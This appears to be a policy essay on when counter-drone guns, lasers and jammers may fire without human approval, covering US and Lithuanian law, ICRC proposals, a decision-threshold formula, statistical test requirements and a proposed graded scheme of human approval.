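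Under the published description, the FAA cannot forbid a system. It can close the airspace around a weapon it considers unsafe, as it did at El Paso, but this disrupts travelers and medical flights rather than the agency that wants to fire. The threat of a closure may still give the other departments a reason to cooperate early.

The review is especially important for jammers, which can disrupt passing airliners' navigation, radar and communications. It covers hazards to aircraft but not whether a system identifies drones correctly, so a system that mistakes balloons for drones could pass. Hegseth said in the announcement that operations on the southern border had shown lasers can be deployed "rapidly and safely alongside civilian aviation." That may be true of airliners since April, but it does not address mistaken targets like those in February.

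### Who may act inside the United States

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying one can be the same federal crime as sabotaging an airliner. Jamming its signals is generally illegal too, so anyone who wants to stop a drone over American soil usually needs specific permission from Congress.

Section 130i of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the armed forces protect designated facilities and assets, such as military bases, from drones. Troops may warn the pilot, jam or seize the drone, or use reasonable force to destroy it.

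A 2018 law gave similar powers to the departments of Justice and Homeland Security for certain missions, including securing the border and protecting federal prisons and major public events. The Energy Department has its own authority to protect nuclear sites.

The 2026 defense act, which became law in December 2025, extended counter-drone powers to state and local police and prison agencies. Officers must first complete federal training and may use only approved equipment. Before the act, a city that wanted to stop drones over a stadium had to rely on federal agents.

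These laws determine who may act, but the crew must still judge whether a particular drone is a threat. Devin Kowalski of the FBI told reporters in November that the government is planning for the worst possible use of a drone, such as an explosive or chemical attack on a crowd. That is a sensible basis for buying equipment and training officers, but a poor guide to judging any single drone over a stadium, which is much more likely to belong to a careless fan. Police also have less reason than troops in Kuwait to leave a system on automatic, since they seldom face dozens of drones at once and any wreckage would fall on the people they are protecting.

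Directive 3000.09 does not apply to police or civilian federal agencies. If a police department buys a jammer that starts by itself, the safeguards will have to come from the approved equipment list, training and the department's own rules.

### Lithuania's simpler rule

Lithuania, which borders Belarus and the Russian region of Kaliningrad, has moved toward a simpler test. In September 2025, after drones had entered from Belarus, its parliament allowed the army to shoot down drones that violate the country's airspace. Earlier peacetime rules were narrower and tied the use of force more closely to the danger a drone posed.

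Under the American laws, authority to fire generally depends on whether a drone threatens a protected place or mission. Lithuania's rule gives more weight to where the drone came from, which radar can establish more easily than its purpose. This works best on a hostile border that few harmless drones cross. It would be less useful to crews on the Texas border, where an incoming drone may belong to a smuggler or a hobbyist, or may be an American agency's own drone returning from patrol.

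The rule also does not solve the problem of classification. In October 2025, balloons carrying smuggled cigarettes from Belarus repeatedly forced Vilnius airport to close. A soldier who sees a slow object cross the border from Belarus still has to determine whether it is a drone.

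## How reliable identification should be before a system acts alone

Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum error rate, and no government appears to have published one for counter-drone fire, whether a person or a machine decides. The FAA gave no figure for the risk when it cleared the border laser in April. According to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026), the accompanying agreement allows pre-approved use under defined conditions.

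The published performance figures are mostly successes. The War Zone's *Army Coyote Drone Hunting Drones Have Scored 170 Combat Kills* gives a total for the Army's small interceptor, but readers cannot tell from that total how many shots were mistakes. In June 2026 U.S. Africa Command tested CURTAIN CALL, which uses cheap drones to defend a base, and DroneXL (2026) criticized the command's account for leaving out the intercept rate.

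### The Red Cross limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty on weapons that select and strike targets on their own. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that the person who switches on such a weapon does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The laws of war still hold people responsible for each attack, so the user must judge in advance whether every strike that could occur, over the whole area and period of use, would be lawful.

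Nobody can do that for an open-ended mission, and the ICRC therefore proposes to restrict these weapons in several ways:

- They may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships.
- Their users must limit the duration, the area and the number of strikes.
- They may operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- A person must supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

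The ICRC would ban any autonomous weapon that targets people or whose effects its user cannot predict. It calls reliability critical but does not specify an error rate.

A Shahed is purely a weapon, but a commercial quadcopter is normally a civilian object and becomes a lawful target only while someone uses it for military purposes. In cases of doubt, the main treaty requires forces to presume that it is civilian. Applied strictly, the ICRC's limit on targets would let an automatic gun fire at Shaheds but not at quadcopters. That seems stricter than necessary on a front line where no civilians fly anything, but about right near a town.

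The position also does not cover law enforcement, which is the likely legal setting for firing on a drone at an airport or on the Texas border. It excludes software that only advises a person, so it does not apply when a crew approves a mistaken label in two seconds.

States are not close to a treaty on AI weapons. In November 2026 a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which states have discussed these weapons, ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on them, which the ICRC (2026) said it regretted. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open.

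### At least as good as a trained person

Another view is that a machine may act alone once it does at least as well as a trained human under the same conditions. The best-known version of this argument comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in the 2000s that robots could eventually follow the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do.

People also misidentify targets, so an automated system could be more reliable than they are. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), former Army Ranger officer Ray Ramos describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching. Ramos authorized the shot, and the platoon wounded two fellow Rangers. The snipers and gunners were probably watching the same movement, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

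Ramos nevertheless opposes removing people from decisions to kill in ground combat. He thinks autonomous weapons may work in "low-clutter environments," including structured airspace. Such airspace may be uncluttered at high altitude, but not in the lowest few hundred meters, where the Thales radar tracked thousands of objects an hour.

The human standard is also hard to apply, partly because a machine makes many more decisions. An operator who wrongly approves 1 in 100 harmless tracks, and considers 20 of them in a shift, makes one mistake every five shifts on average. A machine with the same error rate that considers 2,000 harmless tracks in a shift makes about 20 mistakes. The comparison should therefore count wrong shots per month of defense. It should also count hostile drones that got through, because a crew too slow to fire at anything would otherwise have a perfect record.

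An automated system should usually be compared with a crew that already has the software's help. Outperforming an unaided operator is weak grounds for letting the system act alone if an operator with the same software and an independent check would do better than both.

### One in a billion

American and European civil aviation regulators expect a system failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They accept higher rates for less severe failures, such as once in ten million hours for those that could kill a few people aboard.

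The limit of one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure comes from past accident rates. Airliners had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one system-caused accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance among them.

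I know of no regulator that applies this target to misidentification by counter-drone weapons. There is reason to be cautious about doing so, because a classifier's failure rate depends on which birds, balloons and aircraft fly past, which makes it harder to estimate than the failure rate of a pump or a circuit.

A useful method sets the strictest limits on the worst outcomes and relies on several barriers instead of one. Suppose a laser's crew and software would mistake an airliner for a drone once in 10,000 encounters, and the automatic shutoff fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, an airliner is in danger once in ten million encounters. But the shutoff relies on aircraft's ADS-B broadcasts, which normally get their position data from satellite navigation. A defense that jams satellite navigation could therefore weaken the shutoff when the laser is most likely to fire.

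### The threshold for firing

None of these proposals determines what to do about a particular track. For that, let $p$ be the probability that the object is hostile, $W$ the harm of a wrong engagement and $M$ the harm of a miss. Firing causes an expected harm of $(1-p)W$, because the object may be harmless. Holding fire causes an expected harm of $pM$. Firing is better when $(1-p)W < pM$, which rearranges to

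$$p > \frac{W}{W+M}$$

If a wrong engagement is 1,000 times as bad as a miss, the probability $p$ that the target is hostile must exceed 0.999. If it is a tenth as bad, $p$ must exceed only about 0.09, and the defender should accept up to ten wrong engagements for each hostile drone destroyed.

The table applies the formula to three weapons in three places. The ratios of $W$ to $M$, in parentheses, are invented for illustration.

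| | Gun | Laser | Jammer aimed at one drone's link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport in peacetime | 99.9% (1,000) | 99% (100) | 91% (10) |
| Border, drone only watching | 99.5% (200) | 98% (50) | 67% (2) |
| Base under attack, friendly aircraft kept away | 9% (0.1) | 5% (0.05) | 2% (0.02) |

At an airport, stray bullets can land on a runway or a house, and the wrong target might be a police helicopter. A hostile drone could also cause a disaster, but controllers can stop flights for a few minutes, which removes much of the danger and lowers $M$. At the border, a miss means a smuggler sees a patrol. At a base under attack with cleared airspace, a miss is far worse than shooting the wrong target.

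The last row applies only while the airspace is clear. If an unknown track might be a returning jet, $W$ must include the lives of its crew, and a threshold of 9 percent would be reckless.

Jamming a whole band needs another term, because it harms bystanders even when the drone is hostile. If $C$ is that harm, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{W+C}{W+M}$$

When $C$ is larger than $M$, the right-hand side exceeds 1, so even certain identification does not justify jamming. An example would be blocking satellite navigation beside a busy runway to stop someone taking photographs.

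The formula also leaves out the option of looking again, which a crew often has. Suppose $p$ is 0.5 and $W$ and $M$ are both 1. Firing and holding each carry an expected harm of 0.5. A closer look that gives the right answer nine times in ten cuts the expected harm to 0.1, so it is worth taking unless the delay adds more than 0.4. The threshold therefore matters most in the last seconds, and a crew with four minutes should spend some of that time looking again.

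### From a threshold to an error rate

The number to compare with the threshold is not the confidence score on the screen. It depends on how common hostile drones are, as the earlier calculation with 1,000 birds and one drone showed. Suppose there are $N$ harmless objects for each hostile one, and the system flags a hostile object with probability $d$ and a harmless one with probability $f$. Firing on a flag is justified only if

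$$f < \frac{dM}{NW}$$

For a gun at an airport, with 1,000 harmless drones for each hostile one, $d$ at 0.96 and $W$ at 1,000 times $M$, the system must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless drone in a million. For a laser at the border, if smugglers fly half of all drones and $W$ is 50 times $M$, the limit is about 2 percent of harmless drones. The second limit is harder to meet than it looks because the system must recognize whose drone it is.

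In a mass attack with ten hostile tracks for each harmless one, the formula sets no limit on $f$. Each track is already 91 percent likely to be hostile, far above the 9 percent needed to justify firing. The defense therefore does better by firing at everything than by waiting for an identification, which is the reasoning behind a "weapons free" order.

On a quiet night, the same base should leave the gun on manual, even though the gun and software are unchanged. With one hostile drone a day, an alarm from Ahmad and colleagues' classifier has only about a 1 percent chance of being real, well short of 9 percent.

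### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system makes no mistakes in $n$ independent trials. If its true error rate is $r$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible, with 95 percent confidence:

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). The same rule applies to a weapon that has not yet hit the wrong target.

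| Clean record | Error rate it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 281 trials | 1 in 94 |
| 1,000 trials | 1 in 333 |
| 30,000 trials | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million trials | 1 in a million |

The first row is the size of an actual American test. Between November 2019 and March 2020, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, testers flew 281 recorded sorties with 11 counter-drone systems at five locations in the Middle East region. Even if one system had handled all 281 without an error, its true error rate could have been above 1 percent. If the sorties were divided evenly, each system had about 26, and even a perfect record would leave open an error rate as high as about 11 percent. The second row is roughly AeroVironment's record of safe laser engagements, which did not test identification.

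Showing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if there are no errors and about 47,000 if there is one. Testers must not stop at the first error-free run of trials and discard the failures before it.

A system can be tested for false engagements without flying 30,000 expensive test flights. Testers can disconnect its weapon, let it track ordinary traffic, and log every object it would have fired at. At the rates Ahmad and colleagues measured, a radar collects 30,000 harmless tracks in three to five hours.

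Those tracks would not be independent, since the same gulls circle all afternoon in the same weather. Testers need many days, several seasons and different sites. They also need to establish what each object was, which can be slow. INTERPOL took about four months to check 61 tests. Even then, a system that has correctly ignored 30,000 gulls may still fire at a rarer object, such as a party balloon. The trials therefore have to cover each kind of object that it would be a serious mistake to hit, above all friendly drones and crewed aircraft.

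Statisticians have objected to the rule of three itself. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a 95 percent upper limit, chosen for caution, may backfire when used in a further calculation. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when several such limits are combined. After a clean record, the limit is about three times the average estimate from a simple Bayesian calculation, so using it in the threshold formula tilts the decision toward holding fire, which is not the cautious choice at a base like Tower 22. A best estimate based on everything known about the system suits that decision better, while the upper limit suits deciding whether to certify a weapon as safe around airliners.

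### New places, decoys and updates

Test results show how reliable a system is only under the conditions tested. The ICRC wants users to understand how time of day, weather and enemy countermeasures affect a weapon's sensors. It considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because enemies try to fool them.

The average error rate is a poor guide to how a system will perform against an enemy. A system that misidentifies one object in 10,000 at random is very safe, but if the error always happens when a drone flies close behind a returning friendly aircraft, an attacker who discovers this can cause it every time. A record of 30,000 trials without an error would not predict how the system performs against that tactic. Testers should therefore also hire people to defeat the system and publish, at least inside government, how long they took to do it.

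Decoys also change the calculation. Russia sends unarmed drones along with its Shaheds. Shooting one down doesn't harm the defender's own side, but it uses up ammunition and attention, so a decoy lowers $M$ even though the label "enemy drone" is correct. An attacker could also draw automatic fire toward a road or a friendly flight path by releasing foil balloons nearby.

Roaten, in *Pentagon's C-UAS organization testing new red-air UAS*, reports that JIATF 401 used several types of target drone to assess an interceptor at Fort Benning, Georgia, in July because varied targets improve the results. The task force has also issued guidance on uniform testing, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon counter-drone task force issues guidance on testing, federal surveillance laws* (2026). The U.S. Army's *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment* (2026) says the first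 data collected under its common standards are available to all the services and to agencies that have joined. Sharing data this way lets testers combine several tests into a useful number of trials, if they all tested the same version of the software.

Strictly speaking, each update to the classifier restarts the test count. Replaying stored recordings through the new version takes hours, which is fast enough for the Pentagon's aim of approving tested software in days or weeks. Developers would soon tune their software to any recordings they could see, so testers should keep some recordings secret and replace those regularly. The ICRC holds that states must repeat the legal review when a change affects how a weapon selects or engages targets. It considers a weapon that keeps learning after activation probably unlawful, and no test record could cover such a weapon.

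### Objections to putting numbers on it

Deciding whether a system should fire on its own often doesn't require knowing how many closed runways are as bad as one soldier's death, which critics can fairly say nobody knows. By the earlier estimate for Gardermoen, about 3 percent of a combined system's alarms would be real drones, and few of those would be hostile. Firing automatically on such an alarm is wrong whether a mistaken shot is as bad as a missed attack or 1,000 times worse. The relative harm of the two errors determines the decision only in the middle range, such as at a base where an attack is likely but friendly drones are still flying.

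Every standing order implies a ratio, even if no one states it. The "risk of inaction" memo that Vincent reported rightly gives weight to $M$. According to an Associated Press count in Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026), through August more than 115 strikes claimed by Iran or its allied militias damaged or destroyed structures at 26 bases and other sites holding American equipment.

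The laws of war require a judgment about each attack, and a commander cannot lawfully fire at what is probably an airliner just because firing is expected to cause less harm overall. The 9 percent threshold is acceptable only where the other 91 percent are birds and the defender's own uncrewed aircraft. Where they may be civilian aircraft, the rule on doubt applies, whatever the expected harm. The ICRC adds that if a slower weapon would let a person intervene and spare civilians, the attacker may have to use it. In drone defense, this would limit automatic fire to cases where a person has no time to act.

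Error rates still matter to that legal judgment, because a commander who must foresee every strike a gun might make needs to know how often it misidentifies objects.

The lack of data on human performance weakens the human standard more than the others. Armies investigate shootdowns but seldom count the correct decisions around them, so the 2003 Patriot figures are among the few available. Estimating a crew's error rate of one in 1,000 to within about 50% would take some 16,000 decisions. Crews could supply these if the system logged their judgments alongside its own, both on ordinary watches and during replays of recordings, and someone later established what each object was. Until then, claims that a machine matches a human operator will rest on guesses about the performance of both.

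### A graded scheme

The scheme below combines the ICRC's limits on place, time and supervision, an ordering of responses derived from the threshold, and a requirement for barriers taken from aviation. No government or organization has proposed it in this form.

| Response | Airport or city in peacetime | Border or quiet base | Base under mass attack, zone cleared of friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
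| Point a camera, alert the crew | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Jam or take over one drone's link | Person approves after a second type of sensor agrees | Person approves; automatic only if the drone is closing fast | Automatic |
| Jam a whole band | Person approves, with air traffic control's consent | Person approves | Automatic for minutes at a time, on bands the defenders can spare |
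| Gun, laser or interceptor against a small object | Person approves, after a camera view and a check on ownership | Person approves, after the same checks | Automatic, with a person watching |
| The same weapons against anything large enough to carry people | Person approves, on positive evidence that it is hostile | Same | Same |

Before a system acts alone, its test record should show that it rarely engages the wrong target. For jamming one link, a wrong-engagement rate below 1 in 1,000 seems enough, which takes about 3,000 trials without a wrong engagement to show. For guns, lasers and interceptors, the rate for crewed aircraft and other protected objects should be below 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 such trials. A much higher rate for birds would be tolerable. These figures are judgments, and a defender with more at stake could reasonably choose others.

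The stricter figure applies even in a cleared zone because clearing can fail, and without the test record it would be the only protection. The Gettysburg's crew mistakenly believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. If a crewed aircraft strays into the zone once in 100 activations, and the gun would fire on one such aircraft in 10,000, then about one activation in a million would end in a shootdown.

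Any change to the classifier should suspend the automatic mode until the new version has passed the replayed trials. As an attack thins out, a detected object becomes more likely to be harmless, so the crew should return to manual approval even if the mode's time limit has not run out.

The requirement for human approval will be hardest to keep for large objects. Attack drones are getting bigger and faster, and a jet-powered one detected late leaves no time for a person to approve an engagement. A commander who lets the system engage such drones automatically needs a way to tell them from light aircraft that does not depend on a missing radio reply. Otherwise, crewed aircraft must stay much farther away, which a base with its own runway cannot sustain for long.
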